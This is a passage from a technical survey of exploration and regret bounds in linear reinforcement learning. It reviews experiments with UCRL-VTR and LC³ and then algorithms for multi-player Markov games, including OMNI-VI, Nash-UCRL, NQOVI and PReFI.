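Value targets with optimism worked well. For the other combinations, 100,000 episodes were barely enough to find a good policy. With random exploration, value targets did worse than ordinary fitting. Ordinary fitting with random exploration did comparatively well in the smaller version. In the two larger versions, UCRL-VTR's regret bound exceeds the largest possible loss, even without the bound's constants. The algorithm still learned in those versions, so the worst-case bound was very loose there.

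The second environment, WideTree, has episodes of two steps. The first action decides whether the reward is 0 or 1. The second determines which of several final states the agent reaches, but does not affect the reward. UCRL-VTR quickly found the right first action, although its estimates of the transition probabilities were poor. Ordinary fitting with optimism was the slowest, because it kept exploring the irrelevant second step. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the randomly exploring agents keep taking the wrong first action in about 5% of episodes, so their regret grows linearly.

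Ayoub and colleagues also tried using both targets, taking the smaller of the two optimistic estimates. The results were very close to those with value targets alone. This agrees with their conjecture that predicting the next state adds little, but WideTree was designed to favour value targets, and all the environments were small and tabular. They argue that MuZero's success without optimism is consistent with these results, because some environments need deliberate exploration and others do not.

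### LC³ on control tasks

Kakade and colleagues tested a variant of LC³ on larger problems, which their theorem doesn't cover. They replaced exact optimistic planning with Thompson sampling, drawing $W$ from a Gaussian centered on the ridge estimate with covariance proportional to $\Lambda^{-1}$. The draws vary more in directions with large widths, so the agent still tends to explore those directions. They planned with a sampling-based method named MPPI.

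The first test used six standard control tasks, with random Fourier features (cosines of random combinations of the state and action). The table gives the average reward over four runs after 200,000 steps. PETS and PILCO are earlier methods that also learn a model. The last column shows the same planner with the true model.

| Task | LC³ | Rank among 11 | PETS | PILCO | True model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
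| Inverted pendulum | 0.0 | 1 | −20.5 | −194.5 | 0.0 |
| Acrobot | 95.4 | 1 | 12.5 | −394.4 | 177.8 |
| Cart-pole | 199.7 | 2 | 199.5 | −1.9 | 199.8 |
| Mountain car | 27.3 | 2 | −57.9 | −59.0 | 24.9 |
| Reacher | −4.1 | 1 | −12.3 | −13.2 | −2.4 |
| Hopper | −1,016.5 | 7 | 1,125.0 | −1,729.9 | 2,995.7 |

LC³ did well on the five simpler tasks and badly on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose foot repeatedly hits the ground. The planner succeeds on Hopper when it has the true model, so the failure came from the learned model. Kakade and colleagues attribute it to the fixed random features, which do not adapt to abrupt contacts. They also found that LC³ worked well without sampling, so these tasks test exploration only weakly.

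A maze provided a better test. The features were one-hot, and the agent had 50 episodes of 30 steps each to get from one corner to the opposite one. With the best setting for the spread of the samples, LC³ reached the goal in all four runs, first doing so after an average of 25 episodes. Neither PETS, which models its uncertainty but does not direct exploration toward it, nor an agent that moved at random ever reached the goal.

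In the third test, a simulated arm and hand with 33 degrees of freedom had to pick up a ball with unknown physical properties and hold it at a target position. The features were the predictions of six physics simulators, each with different random properties for the ball. The agent learned how to combine these predictions, much as in a linear mixture model. In results averaged over 12 runs, it succeeded within 10 attempts. When the planner used only one of the simulators as its model, it moved the hand to the ball but could not lift it.

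The algorithm made no progress on this task with random Fourier features, and little with the top layers of a neural network that Kakade and colleagues had trained on 30 optimised trajectories from the correct model. The formula for the width was the same in each case, but the features differed in how well a linear function of them could predict the next state. The theory assumes that such a function can predict it exactly.

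These experiments also depart from the theory by using an approximate planner and by tuning the spread of the samples instead of using a radius with a proven guarantee. But the neural network's features stayed fixed while the agent explored, so the elliptical potential lemma still applied to the widths computed from them.

The lemma can fail if the agent keeps training the network. Suppose that $\lambda = 1$ and that in every round the updated network maps all past observations to $(1,0)$ and the next one to $(0,1)$. If the agent recomputes $\Lambda$ with the current features, every width is 1, and the squared widths sum to $n$ after $n$ rounds. If it keeps the old features in $\Lambda$, the lemma bounds the widths again, but $\Lambda$ no longer describes the data used for the current network's predictions, so a width can be small even when the prediction is poor.

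## Players whose features describe the joint action

So far, a single agent has chosen every action. In a Markov game, several players act in the same environment, and the next state depends on all of their actions. At each step $h$, players $1,\dots,n$ observe the state $s$ and choose their actions simultaneously. Player $i$ receives a reward $r_{i,h}(s,a)$, where $a = (a_1,\dots,a_n)$ is the joint action, and the environment draws the next state from $P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)$. A policy now assigns a probability distribution over actions to each state and step, because opponents can exploit a predictable player.

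In a two-player zero-sum game, player 1 tries to maximise the total reward and player 2 tries to minimise it. We write $a$ and $b$ for their actions, $\pi$ and $\nu$ for their policies, and $V^{\pi,\nu}$ for the expected total reward. Rewards here lie between $-1$ and $1$, so values lie between $-H$ and $H$. Turn-based games are the special case in which only one player's action matters in each state.

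### Equilibria and measures of success

In a Nash equilibrium, the players act independently and none can gain by changing its own policy alone. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 if the two choices match and loses 1 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, written $V^\star$, which is 0 in matching pennies.

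For a zero-sum game with a single step, linear programming finds an equilibrium quickly. In a general-sum game, where one player's gain need not be the other's loss, finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally hard. A coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to find. It is a joint distribution $\xi$ over the players' actions such that no player gains by committing to a fixed action before the draw. If player 1 maximises $u_1$ and player 2 minimises $u_2$, the conditions are

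$$\mathbb E_\xi[u_1(a,b)] \ge \mathbb E_\xi[u_1(a',b)], \qquad \mathbb E_\xi[u_2(a,b)] \le \mathbb E_\xi[u_2(a,b')]$$

for all fixed actions $a'$ and $b'$. These inequalities are linear in $\xi$, so a linear program can solve them.

Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing. A driver who goes while the other stops earns 1, a driver who stops earns 0, and both lose 10 if both go. A traffic light that lets one of them go at random produces a coarse correlated equilibrium, because each driver earns 0.5 on average by obeying it but would earn $-4.5$ by always going and 0 by always stopping. Without the light, if each driver independently went half the time, each would earn $-2.25$ on average and would do better by stopping.

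Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*, use two measures of success for zero-sum games. When the learner controls both players, the measure is the total duality gap,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^K\Big(V_1^{*,\nu_k}(s^{(k)}) - V_1^{\pi_k,*}(s^{(k)})\Big).$$

Here $V^{*,\nu}$ is the most player 1 can earn against $\nu$, and $V^{\pi,*}$ is what player 1 earns with $\pi$ when player 2 plays a best response to it. The gap in an episode is zero exactly when the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

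When the learner controls only player 1, it cannot make the opponent play an equilibrium. The measure is then regret against the value of the game,

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^K\Big(V_1^\star(s^{(k)}) - V_1^{\pi_k,\nu_k}(s^{(k)})\Big),$$

which can be negative if the opponent plays badly. Low regret does not imply a small gap. If player 1 always shows heads against an opponent who plays at random, the regret is zero. But an opponent who noticed the pattern could always win, so the duality gap is 1 in every episode.

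### Why the estimates remain valid

Xie and colleagues assume that the game is linear in known joint features,

$$P_h(s'\mid s,a,b) = \sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a,b)\,\mu_{h,i}(s'),$$

and that the reward is linear in $\phi$ too. If the learner observes both actions, ridge regression works as before. The players may change their policies in every episode, but the transition law for a given joint action stays the same.

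Suppose the owner of the machine decides whether to run it, and a customer chooses light or heavy use. In the earlier example, running a good machine gave an expected next value of 0.75 under light use and 0.35 under heavy use. If the customer switches from light to heavy use after 50 episodes, both numbers remain correct and the owner's old data remain useful. An owner who recorded only "run" would see the average next value fall from 0.75 to 0.35 without any change in the machine.

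The confidence set also remains valid. The self-normalised bound requires the noise $V(s') - [P_hV](s,a,b)$ to have mean zero given the record, which now includes both actions. The opponent may choose $b$ using the entire history, or even knowledge of the true transition law, as long as it does so before the environment draws $s'$. Value functions that depend on past data still require the covering argument.

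The elliptical potential lemma applies unchanged because it holds for every sequence of bounded vectors. An opponent can steer play toward joint actions the learner is uncertain about, but each such visit adds data in the direction of that joint action's feature vector.

### Upper and lower values in self-play

OMNI-VI (optimistic minimax value iteration), the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, extends LSVI-UCB to zero-sum games. When it controls both players, it has to be optimistic for each, so it works backwards through the episode with an upper value estimate $\overline V$ and a lower value estimate $\underline V$. At each step it runs two ridge regressions on the same features, one with targets $r+\overline V(s')$ and one with targets $r+\underline V(s')$. It adds $\beta w$ to the first prediction to get $\overline Q$ and subtracts $\beta w$ from the second to get $\underline Q$. Both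 regressions use the same $\Lambda$ and the same widths $w$.

The algorithm then has to turn these into values for each state, which requires choosing actions for both players. One might let player 1 find its safest policy in the matrix $\overline Q(s,\cdot,\cdot)$ and player 2 find its safest in $\underline Q(s,\cdot,\cdot)$. Xie and colleagues warn that this does not give valid upper and lower values. Suppose the learner knows three payoffs of a one-step game and only a range for the fourth:

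| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | between 0 and 1; in truth 0.9 |

In the upper matrix, player 1's safest choice is $a_1$, which guarantees 0.5. In the lower matrix, both of player 2's actions hold player 1 to 0.5, so player 2 may pick $b_2$. The upper and lower estimates for $(a_1,b_2)$ are both 0.5, so the algorithm would compute a gap of zero. It would keep playing this pair and never try $(a_2,b_2)$, although player 1 could earn 0.9 by switching to $a_2$.

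Avoiding this requires each player's choice to be a good response to what the other actually does. OMNI-VI therefore uses a stage game in which player 1 maximises $\overline Q$ and player 2 minimises $\underline Q$. Since the two matrices differ, the stage game is general-sum even though the original game is zero-sum. In the example, $(a_1,b_2)$ is not an equilibrium of the stage game, because player 1 can raise $\overline Q$ to 1 by switching to $a_2$. The pair $(a_1,b_1)$ is an equilibrium of both the stage game and the true game.

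A Nash equilibrium of the stage game would be hard to compute, but a coarse correlated equilibrium $\xi$ is enough. Let $\pi$ and $\nu$ be the two players' separate distributions under $\xi$, and suppose that $\overline Q \ge Q^{*,\nu}$, the action values when player 1 responds optimally to $\nu$. Then

$$\overline V(s) = \mathbb E_\xi\,\overline Q(s,a,b) \;\ge\; \max_{a'}\,\mathbb E_{b\sim\nu}\,\overline Q(s,a',b) \;\ge\; \max_{a'}\,\mathbb E_{b\sim\nu}\,Q^{*,\nu}(s,a',b) = V^{*,\nu}(s).$$

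The first inequality is the equilibrium condition, which concerns only commitments to a fixed action. The same argument shows that $\underline V \le V^{\pi,*}$. The duality gap in an episode is therefore at most $\overline V_1 - \underline V_1$ plus a small rounding error, explained below.

From here, the proof follows the one for LSVI-UCB. Each of the two predictions can be off by $\beta w$, and each carries a bonus of $\beta w$, so $\overline Q - \underline Q$ is at most the expected difference one step later plus $4\beta w$. The players draw their actions from $\xi$, so $\Lambda$ gains data on the joint actions whose widths appear in the bound. With $\beta$ of order $dH$, the total duality gap is at most of order

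$$\sqrt{d^3H^3T},$$

the same order as the regret of LSVI-UCB.

The covering argument, however, requires changing the algorithm. In a general-sum game, a tiny change in the payoffs can cause a large change in the equilibrium value. Suppose player 2 is almost indifferent between two actions, while player 1 would earn 1 under the first and 0 under the second. A small change in player 2's payoffs can then change player 1's value by 1. This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, because player 2 is indifferent only if player 1 is too.

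A finite list of action-value functions therefore does not give a finite list of state values. OMNI-VI solves this by rounding the regression weights and the bonus matrix to a fine grid and computing the equilibrium of the rounded game. If rounding changes each payoff by at most $\varepsilon$, no player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating from this equilibrium in the original stage game. With $\varepsilon = 1/(KH)$, this adds at most 8 to the total gap over all $K$ episodes. Rounding takes on the order of $d^2$ operations, and the algorithm runs in time polynomial in $d$, $H$, $K$ and the number of actions. Xie and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could avoid rounding.

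The learner can also use the two estimates to choose its final pair of policies. After a run of LSVI-UCB, the standard conversion picks the policy from a random episode. Here, if every episode starts in the same state, the learner can pick the pair from the episode with the smallest $\overline V_1 - \underline V_1$, which it has already computed. That pair is an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium after on the order of $d^3H^5/\varepsilon^2$ steps.

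### Playing against an opponent

When the learner controls only player 1, it needs just the upper estimate. OMNI-VI solves a zero-sum stage game with the payoff matrix $\overline Q$ and plays player 1's equilibrium strategy. Rounding is unnecessary because the value of a zero-sum game changes little when its payoffs change slightly. Regret is again at most of order $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$, even against an opponent who always plays the best response to the learner's current policy.

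The guarantee does not require the learner to take advantage of a weak opponent. If the opponent in matching pennies always shows heads, a learner that plays at random earns 0 per game on average and has no regret, but it could earn 1 by showing heads too. Xie and colleagues suggest comparing the learner with the best fixed policy in hindsight instead, and expect this to require a different algorithm.

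### The optimal rate for linear mixture games

In *Almost Optimal Algorithms for Two-player Zero-Sum Linear Mixture Markov Games*, Chen, Zhou and Gu (2021) reduce the bound for self-play to order $dH\sqrt T$. The game's transition law is a linear mixture of known laws that depend on both players' actions. Their algorithm, Nash-UCRL, combines the variance-weighted regression of UCRL-VTR+ with upper and lower values, and computes an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium at each stage.

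The features in value-targeted regression depend on the value function, so Nash-UCRL keeps separate covariance matrices for the upper and lower values, while OMNI-VI can use one matrix for both. However, Nash-UCRL needs no covering argument and therefore no rounding.

The $\sqrt T$ rate is optimal up to logarithms. A game in which player 2's actions have no effect is a single-agent problem, so Chen and colleagues argue that the single-agent lower bound of order $dH\sqrt T$ also holds for linear games. The upper bound for OMNI-VI is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{dH}$.

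The two kinds of game overlap, but neither contains the other. Suppose the players choose whole numbers $a$ and $b$, and the number of customers in a queue grows by a Poisson-distributed amount with mean $a+b$. This game is a mixture with a single known law, but writing it as a linear game would take infinitely many features, because no finite set of measures spans the Poisson distributions for all possible means.

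### More than two players

*Finite-sample Guarantees for Nash Q-learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Cisneros-Velarde and Koyejo, 2023) extends the approach to general-sum games with $n$ players. Their algorithm NQOVI keeps an optimistic action-value function for each player, computes a Nash equilibrium of the resulting stage game, and has all players follow it. The regret in an episode is the most that any one player could have gained by switching to its best response.

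NQOVI's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{d^3H^5K} = \sqrt{d^3H^4T}$, which is $\sqrt H$ times the bound for LSVI-UCB. The bound depends directly on the number of players only through a logarithm, although $d$ may also depend on that number. The bound guarantees only that the players' policies are close to some equilibrium on average, so the players need not settle on one equilibrium.

A coarse correlated equilibrium would not serve the same purpose here. In a zero-sum game, the bound $\overline V_1 - \underline V_1$ holds for the players' separate policies as well as their joint one, but in a general-sum game the separate policies may not form an equilibrium, as with the drivers who lose their traffic light.

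NQOVI therefore has to solve a hard problem many times, because its regression targets require an equilibrium value at every next state from past episodes, and the action-value functions change in each episode. With $H = 10$ and $K = 1{,}000$, it solves about 4.5 million stage games. The regret bound depends on the number of episodes and does not measure this computation.

The table omits constants and logarithms. The last column gives the number of steps after which each bound falls below $T$ for $d=H=10$.

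| Algorithm | Game | Solved at each stage | Bound | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMNI-VI, self-play | zero-sum, linear | coarse correlated equilibrium | $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ | 1 million |
| OMNI-VI, one player | zero-sum, linear | zero-sum Nash equilibrium | $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$ | 1 million |
| Nash-UCRL | zero-sum, linear mixture | coarse correlated equilibrium | $dH\sqrt T$ | 10,000 |
| NQOVI | general-sum, linear | general-sum Nash equilibrium | $\sqrt{d^3H^4T}$ | 10 million |

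### Replacing the Nash equilibrium

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) shows with a simple example that Nash equilibria of estimated games are also unstable. Two players each earn 1 if both choose the first action, $\alpha$ if both choose the second, and 0 if their choices differ. Both matching choices are equilibria. Standard selection rules pick the first if $\alpha<1$ and the second if $\alpha>1$, so when $\alpha$ is near 1, a small estimation error can change both players' actions.

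The RQRE-OVI algorithm replaces the Nash equilibrium with a risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium, in which a player's probability of choosing an action rises smoothly with its expected payoff. A common version makes the probability proportional to $e^{cu}$, where $u$ is the payoff and $c$ is the precision. With $c=1$ and no risk aversion, raising $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers the probability of the first action only from 0.524 to 0.474. The smoothing has to be strong enough, however, because at $\alpha=1$ the same game has three quantal response equilibria once $c$ exceeds 2.

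A risk-sensitive player gives extra weight to other players' actions that would hurt it. When players are fully rational and risk-neutral, the leading term of RQRE-OVI's regret bound has order $\sqrt{d^3H^4T}$, the same as NQOVI's. Smoothing increases this term, and errors in computing the equilibria or estimating the risks add terms that grow linearly with $T$.

Gonzales and colleagues tested the algorithm on two cooperative tasks. One was a version of Stag Hunt for two agents on a 9 by 9 grid. An agent that hunts hare earns 2 whatever its partner does, while an agent that hunts stag earns 4 if its partner does too and 0 otherwise. Hunting stag therefore earns more on average only if the partner hunts stag more than half the time. The less risk-averse agents learned to hunt stag and reached a team return of about 60, while the most risk-averse learned to hunt hare and reached about 20. The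 stag hunters' returns fell sharply when the partner sometimes took a fixed action instead of following its policy.

The second task was Overcooked, in which two agents prepare soup in a small kitchen. When the partner deviated with probability 0.3, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return. NQOVI, the risk-neutral version and the less risk-averse agents kept less than 40%. In pairs of agents trained by different algorithms, moderately risk-averse agents earned about two to three times as much as their NQOVI partners. The risk-neutral version did about as well as NQOVI, so risk aversion seems to matter more here than smoothing.

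Percentages of this kind can favour cautious agents. For example, a pair that keeps all of a return of 20 earns less than a pair that keeps 40% of a return of 60, or 24.

### When the environment may also change

A policy learned in a simulator may perform badly if the simulator differs from the real environment. Zheng and Lin (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, evaluate each player under the worst transition law near the simulator's. In their linear game, the features are non-negative and sum to 1, and each $\mu_{h,j}$ is a probability distribution. In the worst case, each of these distributions can differ from the simulator's by up to $\sigma$ in total variation distance.

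Without further assumptions, the regret of any algorithm can be of order $\sigma T$. Zheng and Lin construct two games that differ only in a bad state. The simulator never reaches this state, so the learner has no data on which joint actions work there, however long it trains. In the worst case, the real environment leads there with probability $\sigma$.

They avoid this by assuming that some state always has value 0, such as a fail state that ends all further reward. The worst case then moves probability $\sigma$ to the fail state and takes it from the most valuable outcomes. For instance, if the next value is 0 or 1 with equal probability and $\sigma=0.1$, the worst-case expectation is 0.4. The learner can compute this from states it has seen. (One of their propositions describes the remaining probability as $\sigma$, but it should be $1-\sigma$.)

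Their algorithm, DR-CCE-LSI, has to estimate the worst case for each $\mu_{h,j}$ separately, and this changes the bonus. In place of $\beta w$, it uses

$$\beta\sum_{j=1}^d\phi_j\sqrt{(\Lambda^{-1})_{jj}},$$

which combines the widths of the individual coordinates. The elliptical potential lemma does not bound the sum of these bonuses. Suppose $\lambda=1$ and every observation is $(0.5,0.5)$. After 100 rounds, the ordinary width is about 0.10, but the new sum is about 0.71 and never falls below 0.70. The learner knows the average of the two distributions well and still cannot tell them apart. Zheng and Lin give an example in which these sums grow in proportion to $K$.

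They therefore add conditions under which the observed features cover every direction. With these conditions, they state a regret bound of order

$$dH\min(H,1/\sigma_{\min})\sqrt K,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest uncertainty level among the players. This is a factor of $\sqrt H$ above the lower bound for the single-agent problem. The radius $\beta$ in their theorem also contains $\sqrt n$ for $n$ players, which the stated bound omits.

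The simulation had two players, five states, three steps per episode and four features, with results averaged over 100 seeds. Each player chose 0 or 1 on the first step. Choosing 1 made the game more likely to enter one of two states, each of which gave a reward of 1 to a different player, instead of a neutral state that gave both players 0.45. From either high-reward state, the game moved to a fail state with probability $\rho$, which was 0 in training. With these numbers, a player gains $0.02-0.1\rho$ by choosing 1, so choosing 0 is better only if $\rho$ exceeds 0.2. DR-CCE-LSI did better than NQOVI where changes in $\rho$ mattered a lot and worse where they mattered little.

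*Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (Zhou and Wei, 2026) studies the zero-sum case, in which player 1 faces both an opponent and the worst transition law. Its method, ODRB, estimates the worst-case values on one batch of data and checks them on another. In a fraction $p$ of episodes, one player switches to its best response to the other's current policy, so that the data cover deviations the main policies would not produce.

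For linear classes, their regret bound grows like $\sqrt K$ if the data cover the relevant directions whatever the value of $p$. If coverage comes only from the best-response episodes, the main terms in the bound are of order $\sqrt{K/p}$, $1/p^2$ and $pK$. Choosing $p=K^{-1/3}$ makes all three of order $K^{2/3}$. Low regret in their sense does not guarantee that the policies are close to a Nash equilibrium, as in the example of the player who always shows heads.

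In their main simulation, Zhou and Wei compared ODRB with a non-robust baseline on ten paired seeds, using a linear mixture game with eight features and 5,000 episodes. The average return after the environment changed was 0.239 for ODRB and 0.230 for the baseline, a difference of 0.0094 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0007 to 0.0182. With another setting of ODRB, the interval included zero. A version without the best-response episodes had a higher return, 0.288, but its estimated distance from equilibrium was about nine times ODRB's. Zhou and Wei conclude that the improvement is modest and does not hold for every setting.

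### The number of joint features

The single-agent proofs work with joint features, but the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of players. If each joint action has its own coordinate, ten players with five actions each need $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ features per state. With $H=10$ and only one state, NQOVI's bound then falls below $T$ only after about $10^{25}$ steps, even ignoring constants. Features for each player's own action alone would total 50 per state, but the transition law they describe can change whenever another player changes its policy.

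Some games have shorter joint features. If only the number of players choosing each action matters, 1,001 features per state are enough. If the transition law is a sum of separate contributions from each player, 50 are enough. Shorter features improve the regret bound, but the stage game still has 9,765,625 joint actions, and an algorithm that lists them all has to compute ten payoffs for each, one per player.

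## Players whose features describe only their own action

In an own-action model, each player $i$ has its own feature map $\phi_i(s,a_i)$, a vector of $d$ numbers that depends on the state and on that player's action alone. For given policies $\pi_{-i}$ of the other players and any function $V$ of the next state, the model assumes

$$\mathbb E_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}\big[r_{i,h}(s,a)+V(s')\,\big|\,s,a_i\big]=\phi_i(s,a_i)^\top\theta .$$

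The parameter $\theta$ depends on both $V$ and $\pi_{-i}$. Player $i$ treats the other players as part of the environment, which is a linear MDP as long as their policies stay fixed.

*Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (Cui, Zhang and Du, 2023) and *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed this model at about the same time. With one-hot features, ten players with five actions each need 50 features per state (5 per player) instead of $5^{10}$ joint features.

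The saving can be even larger in a congestion game, where each player picks a set of roads and receives a payoff for each road in the set that depends on how many others use that road. With 20 roads, a player may have about a million sets to choose from. But when the other players' policies are fixed, each road has a single expected payoff, so 20 features are enough.

Cui and colleagues were also motivated by experiments in which independent PPO, a method where each player learns the value of only its own actions, performs surprisingly well even though these values change whenever another player's policy does.

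### Where the single-agent argument fails

Ridge regression needs one parameter that fits all observations. Suppose player $i$ pools its whole history. Observation $j$ has features $x_j$ and target $y_j = x_j^\top\theta_j+\eta_j$, where $\theta_j$ is the parameter for the policies that the others used at the time. If $\theta$ is the parameter for their current policies, the error is

$$\hat\theta-\theta=-\lambda\Lambda^{-1}\theta+\Lambda^{-1}\sum_j\eta_jx_j+\Lambda^{-1}\sum_jx_jx_j^\top(\theta_j-\theta).$$

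The first two terms are shrinkage and noise, and $\beta w$ still bounds their effect on a prediction. The third term is a bias from old samples. It does not average out, and the radius $\beta$ does not include it.

Suppose an owner always runs a good machine and has one feature, equal to 1. The customer chooses light use for 500 episodes and heavy use afterward, so the expected next value falls from 0.75 to 0.35. Let $\lambda=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, and let every observed value equal its mean.

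| Episodes | Estimate | Current true value | Error | $\beta w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500, just before the switch | 0.749 | 0.75 | 0.001 | 0.123 |
| 500, just after the switch | 0.749 | 0.35 | 0.399 | 0.123 |
| 1,000 | 0.549 | 0.35 | 0.199 | 0.088 |
| 2,000 | 0.450 | 0.35 | 0.100 | 0.064 |
| 5,000 | 0.390 | 0.35 | 0.040 | 0.041 |

The error bound becomes valid again only after about 4,700 episodes, provided the customer does not switch a second time. At 1,000 episodes, half the data come from a law that no longer holds, but $\Lambda$ weights all the data equally.

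The elliptical potential lemma still holds. The squared widths over 1,000 episodes sum to 7.5, below the bound of 13.8, and the sum would be the same with a customer who never switched. But a small width now means only that the owner has run the machine often, and the owner may still not know what running it is worth today.

Optimism can fail too. Suppose the customer starts with heavy use, and the owner has an alternative with a constant reward of 0.5. After about 320 episodes, the estimate plus bonus for running the machine drops below 0.5, so the owner stops running it and collects no more data on it. If the customer later switches to light use, running the machine would be worth 0.75, but the owner keeps choosing the alternative. The owner then loses 0.25 in every remaining episode, so regret grows linearly.

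LSVI-UCB recomputes $V(s')$ for every old transition when its value function changes. Doing so does not help here, because the old next states $s'$ were drawn from the wrong distribution.

No algorithm can fully solve the problem against an arbitrary opponent. Wang and colleagues cite a lower bound by Liu and coauthors showing that regret against adversarial opponents in Markov games can be exponential in the episode length. The fixes below therefore assume that all players run the same algorithm and can keep their policies fixed while one of them collects data.

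### Which policies the others may use

The linear equation cannot hold for all policies of the other players unless the game is very simple. If two of their policies differ only in state $s_0$, and this difference affects where player $i$ goes from $s_0$, then for some next state the two policies give parameters that differ by a nonzero vector $v$. Both parameters give the same predictions in every other state, so $v$ is orthogonal to all features there. But $v$ is not orthogonal to some feature vector of $s_0$, so that feature vector is outside the span of the features of all other states.

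At most $d$ states can have such a vector, so with $n$ players, actions can influence the transitions in at most $nd$ states. Wang and colleagues call such a game "essentially tabular".

They avoid this by requiring linearity only for policies that choose the action with the largest $\phi_i(s,a_i)^\top\omega$, for some vector $\omega$. Cui and colleagues require it only for policies that their algorithm evaluates. In one of their examples, a known function sorts similar states into groups, and the features are a one-hot encoding of the group and the player's own action. Linearity holds if each of the other players follows the same policy in every state of a group. The algorithm uses only such policies, because states in the same group have the same features and therefore the same estimates.

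### Storing policies instead of data

PReFI, the algorithm of Cui and colleagues, discards old samples and keeps old policies. It works backwards through the episode, so when it reaches step $h$, it has fixed the value estimates for step $h+1$. Each player also has a candidate policy for step $h$ at that point.

The players collect a new dataset to estimate the value of player $i$'s actions against the others' candidate policies. For each sample, they draw a stored policy at random and follow it for the first $h-1$ steps. At step $h$, player $i$ continues with the stored policy while the others use their candidates. All samples in the dataset then have the same parameter $\theta$, and the players fixed the value function in the targets before drawing the samples. The bound $\beta w$ therefore holds again, without a covering argument. In the machine example, an owner who used only the 500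 episodes after the switch would estimate 0.349, within 0.001 of the true value.

Replaying the stored policies preserves exploration, because a player that threw away its data and followed only its newest policy might no longer reach states it had found earlier.

Each player then updates its candidate with a no-regret algorithm, for example exponential weights:

$$\pi_i^{t+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_i^t(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta\,\overline Q_i^t(s,a)},$$

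where $\overline Q_i^t$ is the ridge prediction plus bonus in round $t$ and $\eta$ is a step size. The others' candidates change too, so the next round needs fresh samples. After $N$ rounds, exponential weights guarantees for every fixed action $a'$ that

$$\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^N\Big(\overline Q_i^t(s,a')-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_i^t}\,\overline Q_i^t(s,a)\Big)\le c\,H\sqrt{\frac{\log A}{N}}$$

with a constant $c$, for $A$ actions.

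The final policy for step $h$ is the average over all rounds. The players use a shared random seed to draw a round $t$, and each follows its own candidate from that round. The inequality above implies that no player could gain much by committing to a fixed action, which is the condition for an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

The shared seed is essential, for the same reason that the two drivers at the crossing need their traffic light.

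Once the players have a policy for every step, they follow it while each player sums the squared widths of the features it encounters at each step. When one of these $nH$ sums reaches a threshold, the players add the policy to the store and start over. The feature maps never change, so the elliptical potential lemma applies to each player's features at each step and limits the number of stored policies to order $nHd$, up to logarithmic factors. The lemma therefore bounds how long exploration takes, and the fresh samples keep the error bounds valid.

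PReFI finds an $\varepsilon$-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in order

$$n^4H^{10}d^4\varepsilon^{-4}$$

episodes, up to logarithms. The number of no-regret rounds and the number of samples per round both grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$, and their product gives $\varepsilon^{-4}$. The resulting policies are Markov, meaning that they depend only on the current state and step. If the features satisfy the linear equation only up to a total error of $\nu$ per episode, the result is an $(\varepsilon+4\nu)$-approximate equilibrium.

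A stronger guarantee is a correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing its action even after seeing the action the joint policy recommends to it. Finding one requires a different no-regret algorithm and multiplies the bound by $A_{\max}$, the largest number of actions any player has.

The players need to communicate only about one bit each time they update the store. Cui and colleagues also give a version without communication, which needs more samples and still relies on shared seeds.

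Some coordination may be unavoidable in games without a fixed episode length. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) shows that players who learn entirely independently and discount future rewards cannot find accurate coarse correlated equilibria in polynomial time. This result assumes that a class of problems that includes computing Nash equilibria takes nearly exponential time. The paper also gives an algorithm that converges in sub-exponential time.

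### Using fewer samples

AVLPR, the algorithm of Wang and colleagues, reduces the $\varepsilon^{-4}$ dependence to $\varepsilon^{-2}$. In each no-regret round, it takes one new sample per player instead of a whole dataset, because the errors of single samples largely cancel over many rounds. It also retrains only when the log-determinant of some player's features has grown by 1, so the number of retrainings is logarithmic in the number of iterations. A simpler version retrains in each of about $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations, using about $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes each time.

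Its bound is of order $n^2d^4H^6A_{\max}^5\varepsilon^{-2}$. The factor $A_{\max}^5$ appears because player $i$ picks its action at step $h$ uniformly at random while collecting data. This factor is 3,125 with five actions, but $10^{30}$ for a player choosing among a million sets of roads. PReFI's bound for the same equilibrium depends only logarithmically on the number of actions.

*Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (Dai, Cui and Du, 2024) combines the two advantages, with a bound of order $n^4d^5H^6\varepsilon^{-2}$. AVLPR's analysis requires knowing in advance a limit on how much a player could gain by deviating in each state. Proving such a limit without uniform exploration would mean solving an open problem about linear bandits with adversarial rewards.

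Dai and colleagues instead estimate the possible gain from the data. The estimate is small on average but occasionally very large, so they repeat the no-regret stage several times and, in each state, keep the run with the smallest sum of estimates over all players. By Markov's inequality, each run's sum is at most twice its mean with probability at least 1/2. The chance that ten independent runs all exceed twice the mean is therefore below 0.1%.

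Access to a simulator reduces the bound further. *RL in Markov Games with Independent Function Approximation* (Fan et al., 2024) studies players who can request new transitions from any state they have already visited. The players maintain a small core set of state-action pairs that covers the feature directions, and sample from it repeatedly. Dai and colleagues report that this gives a bound of order $n^2d^2H^6\varepsilon^{-2}$.

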